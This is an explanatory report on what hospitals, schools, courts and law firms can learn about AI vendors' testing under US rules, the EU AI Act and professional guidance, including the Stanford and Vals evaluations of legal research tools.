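ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), opens by saying that ONC wants to reduce the burden on developers and lower barriers to entry, and expects hospitals to gain a wider choice of products. According to Nonalgorithmic's essay on the decision, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC made three arguments specific to AI: clinicians rarely opened the model cards (its name for the attributes) during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety belongs to the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* says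 the proposal also cited the White House's deregulatory policy on AI.

HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year continuing forever. This figure doesn't show how much the AI disclosures cost, so the cost argument is hard to judge from it. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that ONC also said the requirements fell on a fairly small group of developers. That could be a reason to drop an uneven burden, but it also suggests that the total cost of this part was modest.

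A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind, because hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams were the ones who needed the information. The old criterion's wording supports their view, since it gave access to "a limited set of identified users", which sounds much more like an AI committee than every doctor on a ward. If they are right, low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the attributes were useless.

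This doesn't show that the committees used the attributes well. The best evidence would be a count of purchases that hospitals dropped, or alerts they reconfigured, after reading the attributes, but nobody seems to have published one. The requirement also lasted less than two years, which gave hospitals little time to build it into their purchasing.

The overlap argument is weaker because the FDA doesn't review many of the decision-support tools inside health-record software, and the nondiscrimination rule applies to hospitals and other providers that use a tool but doesn't require the tool's vendor to publish test results.

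ONC was more receptive to a similar objection elsewhere in the rule. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that providers feared having to verify those features themselves, and that small and rural providers worried most because they have the least bargaining power. Gayed, who writes for investors, defends the different outcomes, arguing that federal rules should still cover security features that buyers can't easily verify, while the market can decide how vendors explain their AI. But a small hospital can't easily verify how a vendor tested a sepsis model either. In a comment letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label, which also tells buyers things they usually can't test themselves.

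Record vendors have said little about whether they will keep providing the AI disclosures. Their trade body, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several parts of HTI-5 but didn't mention those disclosures. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, says that Epic has promised to keep providing its documentation voluntarily, but doesn't give a source. A hospital that relies on this promise should get it in writing. It could also use the 31 attributes as a list of disclosures to require in the contract.

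### Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI

The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits most US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and researchers. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

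It advises hospitals buying a tool to find out how the vendor tested and validated it and whether the vendor looked for bias. It also advises them to consider whether the test data resembled their own patients, and to keep monitoring the tool after they start using it. The two organisations also planned more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification.

None of this binds vendors. The guidance is also voluntary for hospitals, although a hospital that the Joint Commission inspects has some reason to take its advice seriously. A purchasing team can tell a reluctant vendor that its requests follow the recommendations of the hospital's accreditor.

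CHAI also publishes the Applied Model Card, a form that a vendor fills in for a finished health AI product. It asks for results under three headings: usefulness, usability and efficacy; fairness and equity; and safety and reliability. Each heading has the same six lines. The entries below are invented, for a tool that drafts discharge summaries:

| Line on the card | What a useful entry could look like |
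|---|---|
| Goal of the metric | Measure how often a summary omits a drug allergy recorded in the chart |
| Result | 9 of 600 summaries |
| Interpretation | 1.5%; six of the nine patients had stays longer than two weeks |
| Type of test | Retrospective test of the finished tool, before clinicians edited the drafts |
| Testing data | 600 discharges from two hospitals that supplied no development data |
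| Validation process and justification | Two pharmacists compared each summary with the chart and a third settled disagreements |

A vendor could also write "98% accurate" in the result line and leave the other five vague, so a hospital should expect a specific answer on every line and ask the vendor to redo any that lack detail.

Other parts of the card cover known risks and limitations, known biases, the level of clinical risk, maintenance, and references to trials or published papers. The card improves on the source attributes by including the product's version and the foundation models (general models such as GPT-4o) it uses, so the buyer can look up the upstream developer's system card. But the results section has no line for who ran each test or who paid for it. The card's funding field covers the product's technical implementation, which leaves the same gap as in HTI-1. A hospital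 can add both questions to the card.

### The nondiscrimination rule and state laws

The nondiscrimination rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, hospitals that receive federal health funding have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination.

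To comply, hospitals have to ask vendors which inputs their models use. Until now, hospitals could get part of the answer from the source attributes, which had to include whether a model used race, ethnicity, language, sex, date of birth and several other characteristics. HTI-5 removes that disclosure but leaves the hospital's duty in place. A hospital can therefore point out to a vendor that refusing to name its model's inputs creates a legal problem for the hospital.

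The rule helps hospitals much less with ordinary accuracy, because a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases in every group of patients might not discriminate against anyone.

State health AI laws tend to focus on what patients are told. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to disclose when generative AI wrote a message containing clinical information, unless a licensed professional reviewed it. Since January 2026, Texas has required health providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. These laws may prompt a hospital to list its AI tools, but neither gives the hospital a right to see a vendor's test results.

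### Which hospitals can test for themselves

With the federal disclosures gone, more depends on hospitals' own testing. In the 2023 survey, 61% of the hospitals using predictive models said they had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% said they had done so for bias. Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

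ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey gives higher figures, with 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias. It also found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI. Hospitals reported on themselves in both surveys, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a full silent trial to a look at a few dozen charts.

The difference is partly due to money and staff, and Epic has tried to help by offering customers free software for testing models on their own data. But small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model quickly. If a sepsis model's true sensitivity is about 60%, a hospital needs about 92 patients with sepsis to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, by the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1²). A large hospital with 100 cases a month could finish in four weeks.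 One with five cases a month would need a year and a half, and the vendor might well have released a new version by then.

A small hospital gets more from pooling its results with similar hospitals that run the same version, or from asking the vendor for results at sites of its size. The vendor may have dozens of such customers and is often the only party that knows who they are.

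## What does the EU AI Act require vendors to hand over?

US hospitals are about to lose a federal disclosure rule, and EU buyers are still waiting for theirs to take effect. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI, whereas the EU chose binding law. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing. Its testing and documentation rules for finished tools cover only high-risk systems and don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

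Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the "provider", which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. That is normally the vendor, even if the model inside the tool comes from OpenAI. The hospital, court or school that uses the tool is the "deployer". (Both definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text.)

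### Which tools are high-risk

A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires a check before sale by a notified body, a private organisation designated to assess products. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs this check because it belongs to Class IIa or higher, so a sepsis alert would normally be high-risk. Manufacturers certify most Class I devices themselves, so an AI scribe sold as a Class I device would not be high-risk. The discharge-summary tool in Groningen, which the researchers who tested it didn't consider a medical device, would not be high-risk either.

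For other sectors, the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III. In education, these are deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring students for cheating during tests. The list covers software that marks essays but not tools that draft lesson plans. It's less clear whether it covers detectors of AI-written coursework, because the entry on cheating refers only to tests.

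The list also covers AI that helps a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar tools for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It doesn't cover tools lawyers use to advise clients, so the same research product can be high-risk when a court buys it but not when a law firm does.

| Tool | High-risk? | Who assesses it | Rules start |
|---|---|---|---|
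| Sepsis alert (Class IIa device or higher) | Yes | Notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Discharge-summary drafter that isn't a device | No | No one, under the Act | – |
| Essay marker | Usually | The vendor | 2 December 2027 |
| Lesson planner | No | No one, under the Act | – |
| Legal research tool for judges | Usually | The vendor | 2 December 2027 |
| Legal research tool for a private law firm | No | No one, under the Act | – |

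The table includes the word "usually" because a vendor can decide that a tool on the list isn't high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the tool doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. A vendor might argue this for an essay-marking tool that suggests a grade for the teacher to confirm, although the suggestion could easily influence the final grade. The exemption never covers tools that profile people.

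### The new dates and the grace period

The rules for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission had wanted the start dates to depend on when standards became available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

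If a vendor lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. A single early sale exempts every later sale of the same type and model. If a vendor sells its essay marker to one school in November 2027, a private school that buys the same model in 2029 may have no right to any of the documents described below.

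Public buyers are better off because vendors of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. A court or state school should get the documents by then, though it may have used the tool for years without them.

The grace period suits machines better than software that changes every few weeks. The Omnibus doesn't define a significant design change, so it isn't clear whether replacing the general-purpose AI model inside a tool counts as one. A buyer has good reason to argue that it does, since a new model can change which errors the tool makes. The buyer should at least ask when the vendor first sold the tool in the EU and what it has changed since.

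### Medical devices may still drop out

Annex I of the Act sorts regulated products into two sections. Products in Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, and the EU has to write any equivalent requirements into the laws for those products.

Parliament wanted the Omnibus to move all Section A products to Section B, but the final version moved only machinery, so medical devices remain in Section A. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which of the Act's duties it can limit because product law already gives equal or better protection. Hospitals may therefore get some of the information through device documents instead.

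In December 2025 the Commission reopened the question by proposing, in a separate reform of device law, to move medical devices to Section B. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that devices would remain within the Act's scope but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific ones later. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

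The campaign group Health Action International opposed the same move during the Omnibus negotiations. Its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law wouldn't close the gap. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, instead describes the device reform as critical for addressing concerns that the Omnibus left unresolved, chiefly having to meet two sets of requirements in parallel. Neither group is neutral, since testing organisations earn money from such checks and manufacturers pay for them.

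How much hospitals would lose depends on what the Commission later adds to device law. They would still get information on a device's performance and remaining risks, because device law already requires manufacturers to give it to users. But a hospital signing a five-year contract today shouldn't rely on the AI Act to get a vendor's test results in 2028.

### Two sets of documents

The Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to write technical documentation and instructions for use. The technical documentation is much more useful for checking how a tool was tested, but the buyer has a right only to the instructions.

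Article 11 requires the vendor to produce technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. The vendor has to describe its testing procedures, the test data and their main characteristics, and the metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination. The vendor must also include test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons", explain why its metrics are appropriate, describe the tool's limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes, and record changes over the tool's lifetime. It must keep this file for ten years and show it to national authorities and notified bodies, but deployers have no right to see it.

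The European Union now lets small and medium-sized companies, and a new category of slightly larger ones, provide their technical documentation on a simplified form. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new category covers companies with fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Many companies that sell software to schools probably qualify. They still have to do the testing, but a buyer who negotiates for "the technical documentation" may receive little detail, and would do better to ask for the underlying test reports by name.

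Article 13 requires the tool to come with instructions for use. These must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the vendor tested, the metrics for accuracy, and anything known or foreseeable that could affect those levels. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the tool could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. "When appropriate", they must give the tool's performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data.

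| Disclosure | Technical documentation (for authorities) | Instructions for use (for the buyer) |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what evaluated the tool | Partly: signed test reports, but no requirement to say who paid | No: only the vendor's name and contact details |
| Which failures the tests covered | Yes: procedures, data, metrics, logs and reports | Partly: tested accuracy and robustness, sometimes the test data |
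| Which failures are already known | Partly: limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes and the vendor's risk assessment | Partly: circumstances that may create risks, without counts or repair status |

The signature on a test report shows who takes responsibility for the test, but it may not show who or what evaluated the results, since the signer may have relied entirely on an automated grader. The Act doesn't require the vendor to name the grader or report how often it was wrong, though a careful authority could ask for this information when it reviews the testing procedure.

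Article 13 also leaves vendors a lot of room to decide how much detail to give. For example, the vendor of a hypothetical essay-marking tool could write that it "agrees with teachers in 91% of cases" and may be less accurate for unusual essays. Or the vendor could write that the tool came within one grade of two experienced teachers on 91% of 1,200 typed essays by pupils aged 14 to 16, but on only 78% of essays by pupils writing in a second language. This version could add that the tool gives high marks to fluent essays that don't answer the question. A teacher could use the second version to decide which essays to mark by hand. The Act requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear", which favours the second version, but nobody will know how strictly authorities interpret those words until enforcement starts.

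Vendors also have to update buyers in some cases. If a vendor finds that its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and, where applicable, tell deployers. It must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the authorities. Neither duty requires the vendor to give buyers a list of known failures. If an AI scribe occasionally omitted a detail without breaching the Act or causing serious harm, the vendor might never have to report the omissions under either duty, even if the scribe were high-risk.

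### Who checks the vendor's work

Under Article 43, vendors of education and court tools carry out their own conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The vendor reviews its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to look at the test results before the tool goes on sale. A school that sees a CE mark on an essay marker in 2028 will know only that the vendor has declared the tool compliant.

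When device law requires a notified body to assess a medical device, that assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The notified body can demand full access to the training and test data and ask the vendor for further evidence or tests. If the vendor's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. The vendor pays the notified body and will supply most of the evidence, but this is a stronger check than anything the Act requires for schools or courts. If an emergency triage tool is both a medical device and on the Annex III list, the vendor follows the device route.

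Too few notified bodies may have the right expertise at first, so the European Union has let existing device bodies assess AI systems under certain conditions, as long as they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A hospital can ask which body assessed the device and whether the certificate covers the AI Act's requirements or only device law. Until August 2028, a certificate that covers only device law is acceptable.

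### What the public database will show

Before selling a high-risk system from the Annex III list, the vendor has to register it in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. The entry will give the vendor's name, the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and how it works, whether it is still on sale or has been recalled, and the declaration of conformity, but it won't include test reports.

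For education and court tools, though, the entry will include the instructions for use, so a school can read them before it chooses a product. If a vendor sells the same research tool to courts and law firms, a firm could also read the court version's tested accuracy and known risks, even though the Act doesn't require the vendor to give the firm anything. The firm would then have to ask whether its own version uses the same model and legal sources.

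The database will also list tools that vendors have exempted from the high-risk rules. The Commission wanted to stop requiring vendors to register these tools, but Lewis Silkin reports that the requirement survived in a simpler form. Each entry will name the exemption the vendor relied on, but the European Union removed the short summary of the vendor's reasons. The vendor must still document its assessment that the tool is not high-risk, and authorities can request it. A school considering an essay-marking tool listed as exempt should ask for that assessment before signing.

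Medical devices that are high-risk only because of device law don't go into this database. The EU has a separate one for devices, called Eudamed.

### What upstream developers owe, and to whom

The Act will make it harder for vendors of high-risk tools to claim that the upstream developer hasn't told them enough. Under Article 25(4), the vendor and any company supplying a model or component for the tool must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. The European Union has now made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The buyer can't demand a copy of the agreement, because it is between the two companies, but can ask what testing information it entitles the vendor to receive.

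Developers of general-purpose models also have their own duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025 and will apply from August 2027 to models already on the market by then. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, the developer must document how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give this to regulators on request. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", the developer must also describe its evaluation methods in detail and any internal or external adversarial testing.

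Companies that build on the model get a shorter package, set out in Annex XII. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, acceptable uses, its architecture, the format and size of its inputs and outputs, and the data used to develop it. The list doesn't include evaluation results, but Article 53 says the package must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a vendor that builds on the model can argue that it needs some results. Developers may withhold trade secrets, and most free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation.

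The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to meet these duties. It includes a standard documentation form, and developers that sign its transparency chapter commit to answering a vendor's justified requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one doesn't create a legal presumption that the developer complies. A buyer can ask whether its vendor has ever made such a request and what it learned. For example, a hospital buying a discharge-summary tool may want to know whether the vendor asked how often the model invents facts and, if not, why.

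An ordinary buyer receives none of this and has to rely on what the developer publishes, such as a system card. But a hospital that builds its own tool on a general model can claim the Annex XII package itself.

Buyers can also become providers by accident. If a court sets up a general chatbot to research the law for judges, it has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 25 makes the court responsible for the provider's duties. The original vendor must then help, which under the Omnibus includes informing the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". This is the Act's clearest right to a list of known failures, but it belongs only to buyers who have taken on the provider's duties. The vendor can avoid having to help by stating clearly beforehand that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so a court should check for that statement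 in the terms of any general AI tool.

### What a buyer can demand now and later

As of December 2026, the AI Act gives a hospital, court, school or law firm almost no right to a vendor's test results. The rules that already apply include bans on certain practices (including most emotion recognition in schools) and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, but none requires a vendor to show a customer how it tested a tool. A hospital buying a medical device can still rely on the information that medical device law requires.

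From 2 December 2027, schools and courts can insist on Article 13 instructions for high-risk tools that the grace period doesn't cover. Hospitals should be able to do the same for medical devices from 2 August 2028, unless the device reform removes that right first. Deployers will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and monitor how it performs. Courts, public schools and private bodies that provide public services must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They can reasonably tell a vendor that vague instructions would prevent them from completing that assessment.

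Buyers have to negotiate for everything else, including the signed test reports, the evaluator's name and funding, error counts for each failure category, and regular updates on known failures. The Act's confidentiality rules bind the authorities and notified bodies that see the technical documentation, but they don't stop a vendor from showing that documentation to a customer. Public buyers can start from the EU's model contractual clauses for AI. A law firm, or a hospital buying a tool that only drafts documents, will also have to negotiate for the basic accuracy figures.

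The contract should also include what the vendor says outside the official documents, such as its answers to a buyer's questionnaire. A false accuracy figure in the instructions for a high-risk tool would breach the Act, and an authority could fine the vendor, but the Act has no specific penalty for giving the same figure in a questionnaire answer.

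## What can law firms and courts find out about legal AI tools?

The AI Act gives law firms no right to see a vendor's test results, but lawyers have a professional duty to understand the tools they use. In the US, the best-known account of that duty is Formal Opinion 512, which the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. The opinion interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form, though it doesn't bind anyone directly.

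### What lawyers have to know about a tool

Under Opinion 512, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, but they needn't become AI experts. They can study the tool themselves or rely on people who know it. How closely they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who wants AI to summarise a large set of contracts first reads a smaller set and compares those contracts with the tool's summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not have to read all the rest.

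The opinion lets lawyers rely to some extent on other people's testing. It says a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's own experience with it has been good, and it advises lawyers to look into a tool's reliability. But it doesn't treat any benchmark or certificate as a substitute for checking. A vendor's test results can still help a firm choose a tool and decide where to look hardest for errors.

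Lawyers can't learn much about a tool's reliability if the vendor publishes nothing. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) note in *Hallucination-Free?* that the California and New York bars expect lawyers to understand the risks and benefits of their AI tools, but that no legal AI company had provided the information lawyers would need to do so.

Guidance elsewhere covers confidentiality better than testing. In its *Technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers* (2026), the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe wants lawyers to know enough about the technology to recognise which tools they shouldn't use and when to consult an IT specialist. In England and Wales, the Bar Council updated its guidance in November 2025 (Law360, *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke*, 2025), after the High Court had rebuked lawyers for citing authorities that didn't exist.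 The law firm Hogan Lovells says the guidance stresses verification and confidentiality but isn't a how-to guide. The guidance also nudges barristers towards private, enterprise-style tools, which large commercial practices can afford more easily than publicly funded ones.

Singapore comes closest to telling firms what to ask. The Singapore Ministry of Law's non-binding *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector* (2026) advises firms to set their own benchmark for acceptable accuracy and compare it with the vendor's test results "where available". But none of the ten questions in its sample vendor checklist is about accuracy, so a firm could get satisfactory answers to all of them without learning how often the tool misstates the law. Four questions cover security and data protection standards, two cover keeping and deleting client data, and four cover customer support, uptime and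 training materials.

### The Stanford test of "hallucination-free" tools

Two companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), have long dominated legal research in the US. In 2023 and 2024 both sold AI tools that answer questions by retrieving documents from the company's own legal database. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company had published evidence for these claims when Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, decided to test them.

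The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't later choose questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of those 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

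The study's definition of hallucination is broader than the vendors'. It counted an answer as hallucinated if the answer contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. The study gives the hypothetical example of a tool that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. *Miranda* is a real case, so a link to it would be "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense. The study counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave correct information without citing anything.

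People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. A fourth grader, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first three 85.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.77).

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
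| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) cites the study as finding that GPT-4, working without a legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three legal tools hallucinated less often, but the last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI did so mainly by not answering. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or badly sourced.

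Answer length also affects the comparison. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, and an answer counted as hallucinated if it contained even one false statement. A vendor could therefore lower its hallucination rate by making the tool write shorter answers. Still, a lawyer who has to check a long answer would probably care more about errors per answer than errors per sentence.

The tools also failed in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinated answers but 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often because the tool misread a relevant case it had found. A firm that knew this could tell its Lexis users to check whether the tool had found the right cases, and its Westlaw users to read the cases the tool cited.

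### The dispute over the product tested

The first version of the study, released in 2024, didn't include Westlaw's main AI research tool. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access three times, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. That product was a poor substitute because it searches articles by the company's in-house lawyers, not cases and statutes, although Thomson Reuters did market the articles as covering all major practice areas. After the first results came out, the company gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

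Thomson Reuters replied in 2024 that in its own testing, AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions customers ask. Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and state that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use, which only the vendors could measure. But without the vendor's questions and its definition of accuracy, the 90% figure is of little use to a firm.

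LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the testing and made a narrower claim: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The company now promises only that the cited documents exist, which is a more honest description of what linking can achieve. Lawyers still have to check whether the documents support the answer.

These rates are too old to use for choosing a product today. The researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing even during the study, and the general models behind such tools have improved a lot since. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises caution because the study tested older versions. The study's definitions and question types are still useful, and a firm could ask either vendor to run the published questions on its current product. Magesh and colleagues held back a random half of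 the questions so that later tests could use material the models hadn't seen. A vendor's result on the public half would therefore be less convincing than an outside tester's result on the other half.

### The Vals reports

Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published two comparisons of legal tools with human lawyers in 2025. The first, the *Vals Legal AI Report*, came out in February and tested CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, Vincent AI from vLex, Harvey Assistant and Oliver from Vecflow on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. According to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), the tasks came from large US law firms, and the tools often did as well as the lawyers or better. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the consultancy Legaltech Hub collaborated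 on the study, Cognia Law supplied the lawyers, and Vals used its own automated system to grade the answers.

The second report, published in October, covered legal research, which was also the subject of the Stanford study. Six large US law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, helped write 200 questions with model answers. Vals put the questions to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. This time, at least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer, without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

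| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
| Lawyers | 71% |

These accuracy figures come from LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The gap between the best and worst AI products is about four questions out of 200, so accuracy alone gives a firm little reason to choose one over another. The legal products scored higher on their sources, averaging 76% compared with ChatGPT's 70%.

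The lawyers' low score partly reflects how Vals graded them. According to Vals AI's October report, *VLAIR*, lawyers tend to write short answers, which lost points for omitting parts of the reference answer, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products. A partner might prefer a colleague's often incomplete answers to a tool that occasionally gives a useless one. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's didn't fall.

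The test also made research easier than it is in practice. Vals told each tool where to look, with instructions such as "Search federal case law to answer this question", and asked no follow-up questions. The answers date from July 2025, and Vals doesn't appear to have published a 2026 edition.

Vals discloses that one or more participating vendors are its customers, but not which ones. In the acknowledgements, it thanks the law firms, vendors and graders but doesn't say who paid for the study. A firm relying on the result should ask about both, although blind grading by outsiders makes it harder for a customer relationship to affect the scores.

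### How the right to withdraw changes what buyers see

The October report can't update the Stanford figures because neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Vals tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. vLex agreed to take part in the October study but then withdrew, telling LawSites that the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise AI tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) describes at least one major vendor that took part but didn't want its results made public.

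LexisNexis withdrew from the February report after Vals had evaluated Lexis+ AI. It told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade had made the results out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that people would take the withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as a sign of bad results.

Withdrawals can bias the published results even if every tool is equally good. Suppose that six tools would each score 75 on average, but luck in the choice of questions gives them 70, 72, 74, 76, 78 and 80. If the two lowest scorers withdraw, the published average is 77, which makes legal AI look slightly better than it is. The lawyers in the comparison cannot withdraw, so their unlucky scores still count.

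It's much harder to draw a conclusion about any one vendor that withdraws. LexisNexis may really have replaced the version Vals tested, since legal AI products change every few months. Market leaders also have less reason to take part than start-ups. A start-up gets valuable publicity from finishing first, but a company that most law firms already use would gain little from winning and could be badly hurt by a lower ranking.

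Vals would probably have fewer participants if it abolished the right to withdraw. The Stanford researchers didn't give vendors a veto, and Thomson Reuters kept them out of its main product until they had published without it. Vals could reduce the bias by reporting how many products it tested, how many vendors withdrew and whether they had seen their scores first. Buyers can ask a vendor directly whether anyone has tested its product without publishing the result, and request a copy. If the vendor's reason for withdrawing was an upgrade, it should be able to supply results for the upgraded version. (Some vendors' contracts also forbid customers to publish their own tests.)

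Vendors do run their own tests. In *From Testcase to Trust*, Alexander and Nodler (2025), who work on AI reliability at Thomson Reuters, describe how the company tests its CoCounsel tool with automated checks, expert review, rotating sets of test cases and continuous monitoring. A firm can start by requesting the latest results and asking how often the experts disagree with the automated checks.

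### Failures specific to legal work

Lawyers need separate results for each category of failure. A lawyer can detect an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to see whether it supports the argument. The table compares how well the two research tests cover six categories.

| Failure category | Example | Stanford, 2024 | Vals, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist | Yes | Partly, within the score for sources |
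| Real authority that doesn't support the point | Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what it decided | Yes | Partly, within the score for sources |
| Overruled law | Lexis+ AI presented a rule as valid and cited the case that had overturned it | Yes | Partly, within the score for sources |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A tool answers a question about Ohio with a Texas case | Yes | Partly, since Vals told the tools where to search |
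| Missed adverse authority | A tool finds three cases that help the client and misses the one that doesn't | Only if the omission made the answer false | Partly, if the model answer included it |
| Leaked confidences | A tool reveals one client's information to another user | No | No |

Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a statement from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was suppressing citations to cases that Westlaw flags as no longer good law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers was removing the citation that would have alerted them that the case had been overruled.

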